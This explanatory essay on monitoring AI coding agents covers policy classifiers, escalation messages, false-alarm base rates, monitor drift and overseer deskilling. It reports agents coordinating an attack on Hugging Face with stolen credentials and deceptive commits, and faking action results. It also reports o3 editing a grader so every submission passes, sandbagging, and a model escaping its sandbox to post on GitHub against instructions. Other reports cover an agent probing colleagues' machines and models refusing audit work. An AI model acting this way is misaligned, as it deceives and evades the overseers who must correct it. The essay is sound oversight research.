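In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a written policy along with the text they classify. They are also fine-tuned, but to apply a policy they are given, so the operator can change the policy without retraining them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results for the larger model. *F1* combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items that get flagged, and is high only if both are.

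| Model | Correct under every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the model before this training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The training helped most when the model had to apply several policies at once. The 46.3% looks poor partly because one mistake under any policy makes the whole answer wrong. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

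OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard, though it gives no figures. Such classifiers are also faster, and OpenAI uses small ones to select the content that Safety Reasoner reads. *GLiGuard* (2026), a trained classifier 23 to 90 times smaller than the models it was compared with, came within 1.7 points of the best F1 on users' prompts. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading model when the subject is nuanced, when developers have too few labels, or when an explanation matters more than speed.

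The engineer has too few labels. At 100 decisions a day, she would need 200 working days to produce 20,000 labels, and at a 3% refusal rate only 600 would be refusals.

A classifier trained on someone else's labels may not suit the person using it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) found that QwenGuard, an image classifier, scored 84.6 on its developers' benchmark but 43.6 and 36.0 on two other groups of tests. A second model, trained on the same data by a different method, scored lower on that benchmark, at 71.8, but much higher on an outside one, so QwenGuard's narrowness came partly from its training method and not only from its data.

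Majumdar and colleagues found the same weakness in text and images from Bluesky, a social network. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard, a safety classifier, had an F1 of 14% using the categories it was trained on and 24% with Bluesky's policy in its input. The general model it came from reached 44%. Training a model to accept any policy doesn't guarantee a better result. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports 91.3% on its developers' own test of adaptability, for a model trained on about 54 million samples. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, that model flagged 34% of the random posts, although people judged only 2.7% of them harmful.

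These results are consistent with OpenAI's claim, which was about classifiers trained on plenty of good labels for their task. Llama Guard had been trained to apply a different set of rules.

### Comparisons of the methods

Nobody seems to have tested documents, retrieval and fine-tuning side by side on a monitor for agents. Several recent studies compare two of them.

Majumdar and colleagues gave the same models either Bluesky's 3,000-word policy or ten past moderation decisions for each type of harm. On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 60% with the policy and 59% with the examples. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, so small differences mean little. With the examples, the open model Gemma 4 caught 92% of harmful posts, up from 67% with the policy, but it also flagged more harmless ones, and its F1 fell from 52% to 47%.

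Typical examples of each harm worked best, while examples retrieved for their similarity to the post did much worse, because the models flagged too much. The examples were past decisions by Bluesky's own moderation system, and about one in six of the posts it had labelled were harmless, according to the annotators. So the models may have learned some of its mistakes, as a monitor would learn the engineer's reflex. Putting the examples in the prompt made Gemma about 6.5 times slower than it was with the policy. Fine-tuning would avoid that slowdown.

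Luo and colleagues had more success with retrieved cases, reporting an F1 of up to 96.3% on a set of agent sessions without fine-tuning. Their system picks similar sessions and reranks them by scenario, type of risk and the agent's behaviour, so it is less likely to return a case that is only superficially similar. Each case also includes reasoning, but a model wrote it to fit a known label, so it may not be why the human annotator chose that label.

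Fine-tuning doesn't always add much to a good prompt. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tested ways to improve a monitor that looks for deliberate deception. Choosing the best of 15 prompts greatly improved the monitor, and fine-tuning the same model on 2,000 synthetic sessions did no better than the best prompt. They tried only one model and one training setup, and caution that more extensive fine-tuning might still help.

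In a test of only 11 operations, Hedwig's trained policy did better than written preferences at catching changes that a cautious developer would want to review. Hedwig flagged all four, plus two that needed no review, while Claude Code, with the same preferences in its instruction file, flagged two of the four. With a permissive developer, Hedwig interrupted four times unnecessarily and Claude Code never did. Shukla and colleagues invented both developers and had a model decide which operations needed a check-in.

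Training also sometimes makes a judge more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), one fine-tuned judge had an inconsistency score of 0.245, compared with 0.530 for its base model, but another judge fine-tuned from the same base only got down to 0.515. Consistency alone is of little use in a monitor, since one that approves everything is perfectly consistent.

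A fine-tuned monitor is also harder to inspect. The engineer can read a policy or a retrieved record but not weights, and even the training data may not reveal a problem. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained agents on synthetic sessions that included hostile acts such as shutting down another agent's process. The agents then leaked confidential information 24.9% of the time, up from 4.6%, and removing the harmful actions wasn't enough to make the data safe. A monitor learns verdicts instead of actions, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to test a trained monitor on new cases, including pairs that differ in a single fact.

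| | Documents | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it carries well** | The purpose of the task, clear limits of permission, whom to ask | Facts about the environment, past incidents | The cost of each error, unwritten norms, the edges of permission |
| **What it carries badly** | Norms and trade-offs that the author can't state | Anything that nobody recorded | Facts that change, and reasons that aren't in the training input |
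| **How people update it** | Edit the text | Correct the source, which the next query then uses | Collect new labels and train again |
| **How people inspect it** | Read it | Read what the monitor retrieved for a decision | Test it on new cases |
| **How it fails** | It has gaps, or the monitor overlooks or misreads a line | The record is out of date, planted or missing | It copies reflexive approvals, or applies old habits to new situations |

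## What comes back to the human overseers

However the monitor gets its context, some of its work returns to a person. It may raise an alarm, summarise a long session, or hold a deletion for a person to approve or reject. This is a second handover, from the monitor back to the engineer. She hasn't read the session that the monitor has processed, but she still has information about the disk that the monitor lacks.

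Suppose an overseer is in a meeting when the monitor stops an agent from deleting `/shared/runs_2023`. Afterwards she finds this message: "The agent wants to delete a directory on a shared disk. Allow?" The monitor may have looked up the owner and found no backup, but the message includes neither fact, so she has to find them again herself or guess. A three-page message could be just as bad if the owner's name is on the third page.

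### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

The best-documented example of this handover is the investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the site. OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine the agents' behavior.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and explain, in unusual detail, why they distrust some of them. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Besides the roughly 1,300 transcripts, they had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. One person would need over thirty working years to read just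 a million tokens of each transcript.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These *analysis agents*, which often managed layers of subagents, looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read themselves. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them roughly $400,000 in free API credits (prepaid use of its models).

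The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were much shorter than the transcripts but still too long to check closely. Wijk and colleagues found the reports hard to understand in many places, and the most important findings were often not highlighted. The investigators tried to check the reports by hand, but a single message or line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of the surrounding text. They had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

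Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it made an early version of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect there were other errors they never caught.

The investigators were short of context too. They thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

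### "Approval from the board"

GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's write-up didn't clearly state that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators then had another analysis agent review the episode. It replied that the first one may have overstated the problem, because the attacking agent had approval from the board and, as far as it knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too. Someone who read only this conclusion might have thought "the board" meant a board of directors. It was the message board where the agents were coordinating the attack, so the approval came from other attackers, who had no more right to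 change Hugging Face's code than the agent did.

Auto mode makes a similar mistake when it treats "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. In both cases, a model gave too much weight to something in the transcript that looked like permission. Anthropic reduces this risk by removing the agent's own text from its monitor's input, but the investigators couldn't do that because the agents' reasoning was part of what they were studying.

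The second opinion also made the account worse. Both opinions came from the same model reading about the same events, so they probably shared a bias. A reviewer who wants an independent check would do better to use a different model or read that passage herself.

Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either analysis agent was lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack themselves ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysis agents also chose which anecdotes the investigators read. The investigators worry that this selection made the attacking agents' reasoning look too innocent, or their coordination too impressive.

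Other findings were much easier to check. To test how complete their transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 random messages and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. They also compared their estimates of when actions took place with 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI. Both checks had a definite answer and a separate record to compare it with. Whether an agent meant to deceive someone is a matter of judgment, so on that question anyone who reads only the summary depends heavily on whoever wrote it.

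Delegating the reading was still a reasonable choice. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they could not have done a similar investigation without AI in the time they had.

### Testing AI auditors against known answers

The investigators couldn't measure how often their analysis agents were wrong, because nobody had a list of correct answers. Hall and Thompson used transcripts from METR's MALT dataset, which contains logs of frontier models working on METR's test tasks. METR had human reviewers label some of these logs for misbehaviour, and those labels served as the correct answers. In October 2026 Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests of AI auditors with two models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

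The auditors looked for *reward hacking*, where an agent cheats on a test task, and *sandbagging*, where it hides what it can do. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

Every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to build a system that solves a programming contest problem. The model found that it shared a code library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It explained the trick in its chain of thought, so an auditor needed no outside knowledge to recognise it.

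The sandbagging cases were harder. Researchers typically produced them by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. The remaining transcript may look like an honest failure, which is probably why the auditors missed about a fifth of these cases.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to audit the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have gotten them to do it, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A refusal is dangerous for an overseer if the software treats it as "nothing found", so the software should report that the verdict is missing.

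These tests are only weak evidence of how well an auditor would catch overeager actions. An auditor can recognize that editing the grader is cheating without knowing who owns the files, but it needs facts about this team to judge whether deleting `runs_2023` is acceptable. An auditor that catches 80% of sandbagging could therefore do much worse at judging deletions like this one.

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They don't consider the auditors they tested good enough when catching nearly every case is very important, but they think auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

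### False alarms when bad sessions are rare

If bad actions were rare, most of auto mode's blocks would be mistakes, and the share of mistakes would be much higher for an auditor with a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose a company runs a million sessions, of which 2,000 are bad, and its auditor catches 80% of the bad ones. The auditor would flag 1,600 bad sessions and 49,900 good ones, so about 97% of its flags would be mistakes.

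| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 bad sessions | 1,600 | 400 |
| 998,000 acceptable sessions | 49,900 | 948,100 |

The company gets 51,500 alarms, and about 3% of them are real. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take roughly 8,600 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for four people. The reviewers would read about 31 false alarms for every real one, and would probably start to dismiss alarms out of habit, just as people come to approve permission prompts.

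Catching more of the bad sessions would barely change this. Even if the auditor caught all 2,000, 96% of its alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.16%.

Human auditors can have the same problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people searched records of AI safety research for sabotage and flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. At those rates, if 1% of cases were sabotaged, only 1.6% of flags would be correct. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a forecast. Its auditors were told to assume a 50% chance of sabotage, and they might flag far fewer cases if they expected it to be rare.

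The usual remedy is a second, more thorough reading of whatever the first one flags, as in auto mode and OpenAI's internal review. Suppose the second reading has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's. About 2,500 false alarms and 1,280 real alarms would remain, so about a third of the alarms would be real. But the company would miss 720 of the 2,000 bad sessions, up from 400.

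The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. If the first monitor flags an acceptable deletion because nobody recorded that the visiting group has moved out, a second monitor with the same information will probably flag it too.

Rare events also make it harder to use auditors for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If an auditor flags a share *f* of all sessions, catches a share *d* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *r* of the rest, the share of bad sessions is

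*b* = (*f* − *r*) / (*d* − *r*)

In the example, *f* is 5.15%, so *b* = (0.0515 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.002, which is correct. But if the real false-positive rate is 5.1% and the company believes it is 5%, the auditor will flag slightly more sessions, and the company will estimate about 3,300 bad ones instead of 2,000. If a fifth of all sessions were bad, the same mistake would raise the estimate only from 20% to 20.1%. Hall and Thompson's suggestion therefore works best for behaviour that is fairly common, such as cheating on difficult tests.

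### What people check, and how sure they are

A person who gets an alarm still has to find out whether something is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed how 36 people made that check while supervising a coding agent without a monitor.

Each participant completed six short Python programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the provided checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, an error that the checks didn't detect. The participants had every requirement in writing, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

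The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The study traces how far they got with each one.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
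| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Participants who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work might not notice. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. In most of the failures, participants similarly checked the work but didn't know what to check for.

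In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.12 when the defect remained and 4.30 when the participant had fixed it, so an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked the right thing. The time they spent was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

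After the first round, participants learned how well their solutions had done, and this feedback raised the share of silent defects they fixed from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. Their confidence was still just as unreliable.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, an occasional real alarm won't keep a reviewer alert through the 31 false ones that follow.

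The tasks were short, the defects were planted and nothing real was at stake. One participant said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowledge of the work itself therefore seems to help more than experience with agents, which is a concern if reviewers lose that knowledge once a monitor does most of the checking.

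The participants could have found every defect from the written requirements and the code in front of them, but the engineer may also need a fact that neither she nor the monitor has, such as whether her colleague kept a second copy.

### Summaries and full records

Developers usually don't read an agent's whole record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers, who described oversight in practice as spot-checking and heuristic judgement. They therefore depend heavily on what a monitor or an agent shows them.

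*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people oversee an agent that works in a web browser, with 12 participants in each. The first study used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Participants found it long-winded and missed small errors that mattered. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

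The second study compared three shorter displays of a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. GPT-5.6 Sol read the Hugging Face transcripts with similar trust, so both human and AI reviewers can have this weakness.

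For the third study, the researchers designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A modest gain in accuracy could easily go undetected with only 12 participants. Still, a clear summary may mainly make people feel that they have checked the agent's work.

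Another approach is to show people only part of the record, but in its original form. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 web agent sessions and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for verifying the answer. Their tool uses a language model to select the pages the agent relied on, and reopens each one with the agent's searches and filters applied. An ordinary link often loses these, so the reader sees a different page from the one the agent used.

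In a test with 14 people, the tool reduced the time and effort needed for tasks that they completed correctly. The comparison leaves out the tasks they got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the tool helps people catch more errors. The selection included 86% of the relevant pages, and a person who sees only the selection may not notice that the rest are missing.

### What an escalation should carry

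When the monitor holds the deletion and asks the engineer, its message should give her enough information to decide without repeating the monitor's work.

| Part of the message | On the shared disk | Closest test with people |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | The command deletes two terabytes. Another user owns the directory, and someone opened a file in it nine days ago. | Selected evidence saved time (HANSEL) |
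| The rule applied | "Soft deny: deleting any other directory on `/shared`" | A display of requirements and assumptions saved time but didn't clearly improve accuracy (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) |
| What the monitor couldn't determine | Whether the results exist anywhere else | None found |
| A link to the original record | The directory listing, open at the owner's name, as it was when the agent read it | Preserved pages saved time (HANSEL) |

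None of these tests involved a monitor that had stopped an action and was waiting for an answer. HANSEL also combined the selected evidence with the preserved pages, so we can't tell from its result which of the two helped.

The open question may be the most useful part of what the reviewer receives, though nobody seems to have tested it. "Allow this deletion?" is easy to approve without thinking, while "Does anyone have another copy of `runs_2023`?" is a question she can answer or send to her colleague. It also gives her something specific to check, which most of the unsuccessful participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study lacked. The researchers suggest that future systems could highlight requirements that no check has covered, but they didn't test this. A company could do so cheaply by sending reviewers the same set of held actions, with the open question included in half of them,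 and counting the wrong approvals in each half.

But a monitor can report only the gaps it detects. If the file system lists the engineer as the owner because she once copied her colleague's files, the monitor will report her ownership as fact. The message will look complete, and she may approve the deletion with more confidence than if she had received no information.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, contains a template for messages of this kind. It gives the reviewer the user's objective, the relevant policy rule, the disputed part of the session, and the state of the system before and after. It also includes the verdicts of two automated judges, how confident each was, and why they disagreed. The explanation of their disagreement is the closest thing in the template to a record of what the monitor couldn't determine. A case goes to a person when, for example,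 the judges disagree, their confidence is low, or the evidence supports more than one reading. If both judges lack the owner's name, they could confidently agree on the wrong answer, and the case might never reach a person.

The template is for sessions that have ended. A message about a pending deletion should also state what will happen if the engineer doesn't reply, since she may be in that meeting for another hour. On the shared disk, the safe default is to leave the directory alone.

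*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether a monitor can write the core of such a message. The monitor receives a real coding session in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, with the objection removed. It has to identify the decision that needed the user's confirmation, describe its effect, and pick out the smallest set of evidence needed to judge it. In one example, the agent cleans up after a session and deletes saved data that the user may have needed. This closely resembles the shared disk case. Because every session contains an objection, the test can't measure how often a monitor would interrupt a user when nothing was wrong. It also doesn't test whether the monitor's message helps people make better decisions.

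The link to the original record protects the engineer against a bad summary. Anyone who followed "approval from the board" back to its source would have seen who had approved what. But a transcript can be wrong too. In at least 96 of the transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation, agents had faked the result of some action. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. To check a deletion, she is therefore better off with a link to the file system, or to a log the agent can't write to, than to the agent's transcript.

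## Keeping the monitor's knowledge up to date

A monitor can judge deletions on the shared disk well in March and badly in September, even if nobody changes the monitor, because people start using the disk differently while the engineer's policy still describes it as it was when she wrote the policy. For example, the visiting group moves out and another team takes over `/shared/visitors`, or a new student runs short of space and puts the only copy of his results in `/shared/tmp`.

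With the values used earlier for this disk, her notes are no use to an ideal monitor once they label 18% of the only copies as scratch. If 2% of the correct labels became wrong each month, the notes would reach that point in about ten months.

### Exceptions that stay and rules that go

People also change the policy, usually for sensible reasons. Suppose the monitor keeps blocking a project's nightly cleanup of `/shared/builds`, so the engineer adds an exception. The project ends and another group starts keeping its results in that folder, but the exception still applies, so the monitor would let the cleanup delete them. Nobody is likely to notice an unneeded exception, because it doesn't interrupt anyone. If each exception had an expiry date, the monitor would eventually block the cleanup again, and someone would have to decide whether to renew the exception.

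A good rule against a rare event would often raise thirty false alarms and catch nothing real, so the engineer may mistake it for a nuisance and delete it. If agents try to delete the visiting group's files once every two years on average, there is about a 61% chance that a year will pass without an attempt. A better test than the rule's record is to give the monitor a transcript with such a deletion, with and without the rule. If the monitor reliably blocks the deletion either way, the rule may be redundant.

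### The Oxford and SaferAI analysis

Small changes like these can weaken several safeguards at once, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines "loss of control" as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop AI's changes inside a company in time to prevent serious harm.

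They used three methods from systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents can happen even when no single part has failed.

| Method | What it examines | Example from the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Whether a plan for controlling a system says who does what | Published documents describe sandboxes and access controls, but not who writes the rules these enforce |
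| STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) | How a control action could cause harm by being missing, wrong or badly timed | A safety team stops an agent too late because the decision had to go through a slow procedure |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | How ordinary variation in people's and machines' work can add up to a failure | Every safeguard gets a little looser under the same pressures |

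They applied these methods to a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. They based the company on AI developers' safety frameworks and risk reports, recent research and laws. As safeguards, some agents work in sandboxes, people normally review code before it joins the shared codebase, and automated monitors read the agents' sessions. People then read a small share of what the monitors flag, roughly thirty summaries a week according to one of the sources, an Anthropic risk report. Because the monitors read a session only after it ends, their verdict may come after a reviewer has accepted the code.

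In this model, the same policies determine the agent's instructions, sandbox settings, review requirements and alert thresholds. People who want to work faster and see fewer false alarms may loosen all of these over the same few months, while the number of code changes grows and the number of reviewers doesn't. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of bad changes, so that one bad change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each miss rate rises to 20%, eight in 1,000 get through if the safeguards are still independent, and 200 do if they all miss the same changes.

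It isn't clear who would notice the combined effect of many code changes, since reviewers look at one change at a time. The published documents also name an officer who can let staff use a model before its full audit, but nobody with a matching power to restrict its use. Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have people in these roles without saying so publicly.

The analysis identifies possible failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. The researchers had no access to any company's operational data, and they say they haven't confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice. They used language models to help generate candidate scenarios, so the list may be skewed or incomplete. FRAM assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so its results don't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor.

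A company could check its own records for signs of drift. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and an intervention, and the volume of agent-written changes relative to the number of available reviewers. They would have the company give the full figures to an auditor in confidence and publish only summaries, because details of gaps in monitoring could help an attacker.

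### A new agent under an old monitor

Exceptions build up over months, but replacing the model behind an agent changes its behaviour immediately, while the monitor's rules and thresholds are still based on experience with the old model. Carlucci and colleagues note that this mismatch could occur when staff get a new model before anyone has finished testing it or updated the monitors.

OpenAI's July post on long-running models describes a real case close to this one. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. A new model, built to work alone for very long periods, often looked for a way around those limits. In one internal test, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then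 published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. The sandbox had presumably seemed adequate partly because those models didn't try very hard to get out.

Replacing the monitor's own model creates a similar gap. Auto mode's 17% miss rate, for example, was measured on an earlier model. The newer model may well be better, but the engineer worded her policy based on how the old one responded to it. She should rerun her stored test cases whenever the agent's or the monitor's model changes.

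### When agent-written code becomes the standard

An agent reads the existing codebase to learn how a team does things, then adds code that later agents will read. Over months, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgement. If that judgement has a consistent flaw, the flaw can end up in the tests that should catch it. Carlucci and colleagues call this *codebase saturation*. It could be a concern at Anthropic, which says that Claude writes 80% of its code.

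For example, an agent might write a cleanup script for the shared disk that deletes any directory nobody has changed for 90 days. A reviewer accepts the script after checking that it runs, and another agent writes a documentation page based on it. Months later, a third agent proposes deleting `/shared/runs_2023`. The monitor looks up how the team treats old directories and finds two sources that give a 90-day limit, although no person ever chose that limit.

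The researchers list as a safety requirement that people establish and maintain evaluation criteria and monitoring tools independently of the system under evaluation. For the engineer, this could mean marking which documents an agent wrote and preventing the monitor from treating them as permission. She or a colleague should also approve every test case, including those drafted by a model.

Code review has a related weakness. The agent's explanation comes with its code, so a reviewer tends to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues think this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

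### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose an agent empties `/shared/tmp` and deletes the new student's results. The engineer can use the incident to improve the monitor.

1. She saves the transcript up to the deletion, along with the owner, dates and backup status of the files at that moment. Without those facts, nobody could later reconstruct what a lookup would have returned.
2. She labels the deletion unacceptable and writes down why.
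3. She makes a second version in which the files really are temporary, so that a monitor can't pass the test by blocking everything.
4. She changes whatever failed. If the monitor lacked a fact, she adds it to the policy or sets up a lookup. If it had the fact but misread a rule, she rewrites the rule. Retraining takes longer, so it makes more sense for a pattern of bad judgements than for one incident.
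5. She runs the changed monitor several times on the new pair and on every older case, because fixing one error can bring back another.

The same procedure works when she overrides a block, except that the case counts as a possible false alarm. Someone should check the case before labelling it, since she may have approved the action without reading it.

OpenAI went through a similar cycle with its long-running model. It paused internal access, then built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions and added its whole-session monitor. If that monitor pauses a session by mistake, the user can tell the agent to continue.

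To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning the safeguards to interrupt people less.

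This is a useful example of the process but limited evidence of how well the new monitor works. OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-positive rate. It also already knew about the situations it replayed when it built the safeguards, so the replays can't show much about how the monitor handles unfamiliar failures. Apollo's test of auto mode handled this better by keeping some attacks hidden from Anthropic. A small test set also leaves a lot of uncertainty. A monitor that caught all of 20 independent cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%.

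In one of the missed cases, the agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and began to explore other machines. Some ran under its own user's name, but it also tried and failed to get into machines that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated these cases as minor because little harm followed, the rating depended partly on luck. The attempt to reach colleagues' machines also resembles the shared disk problem, because it was unacceptable only on account of who owned the machines.

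A repair can go too far. Carlucci and colleagues list overcorrection as a possible failure, in which one incident shifts someone's threshold so much that it creates a new kind of error. An engineer who has just lost a student's results might ban all deletions, and the disk would fill up. Her test with the temporary files would show the problem immediately.

### Who can still correct the monitor

All of these repairs depend on someone who can tell that the monitor was wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that delegating work to agents erodes this ability. It builds on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As an automated system does more, its operators lose skill and awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they need to step in.

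With AI agents, they argue, people get fewer chances to look for evidence and work through problems themselves, so their skills fade, and newcomers may never acquire them. Overseers then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it reads well. If a company counts the resulting approvals as successes and trains its agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve. This would make the next bad action harder for the engineer to spot.

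The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues cites mostly indirect evidence. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay isn't oversight, and a change in brain activity doesn't prove that a skill was lost. Some developers report that supervising coding agents is stultifying, which is believable but could reflect boredom. Other research the paper cites found that skill and vigilance declined with sustained AI use. The argument most needs a study that tested the same overseers of agents before and after months of delegation, and the paper doesn't describe one.

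The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes much the same case. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time even though the information they needed to catch the problem was available. But pilots whose skills hadn't declined could make these errors too, if they trusted the automation and didn't check.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides more direct evidence on coding agents. (Passi worked on both papers.) It reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found that developers used shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. The interviews can't show whether these developers used to be more careful. If skill does fade, though, it probably matters, because advanced programmers fixed far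 more silent defects than beginners did in Dissanayake and colleagues' small study.

One reply is that people can move from approving actions to designing and auditing monitors. The interviews offer some support for this, since developers also set limits before an agent started and planned the work with it, besides watching agents and reviewing their output. Designing and auditing monitors could also be a better use of an engineer's time than approving deletions one at a time, because a good test case can improve the monitor's decisions on many later deletions.

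Mitchell and colleagues answer two similar objections. They respond to the claim that people will adapt by arguing that agents are improving too fast, and that following an agent's plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a search result. They respond to the claim that better tools will solve the problem by arguing that people can't make use of an explanation without the skills they are losing.

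In the engineer's case, the reply seems fairly strong as long as she hands over only the monitoring. She knows about her colleague's results from their working together, not from approving prompts. If she was approving 97% of the prompts, often without reading them, she wasn't getting much practice either. But if agents also start to run the simulations, organise the disk and deal with the visiting group, she would hear less about whose data is whose, and her test cases would gradually stop matching what is on the disk. Her successor might never have managed the disk by hand and could struggle to write good test cases at all.

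Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, rotation between tasks and audits of past decisions. The World Economic Forum compares working without AI to pilots regularly flying without autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, but they acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance.

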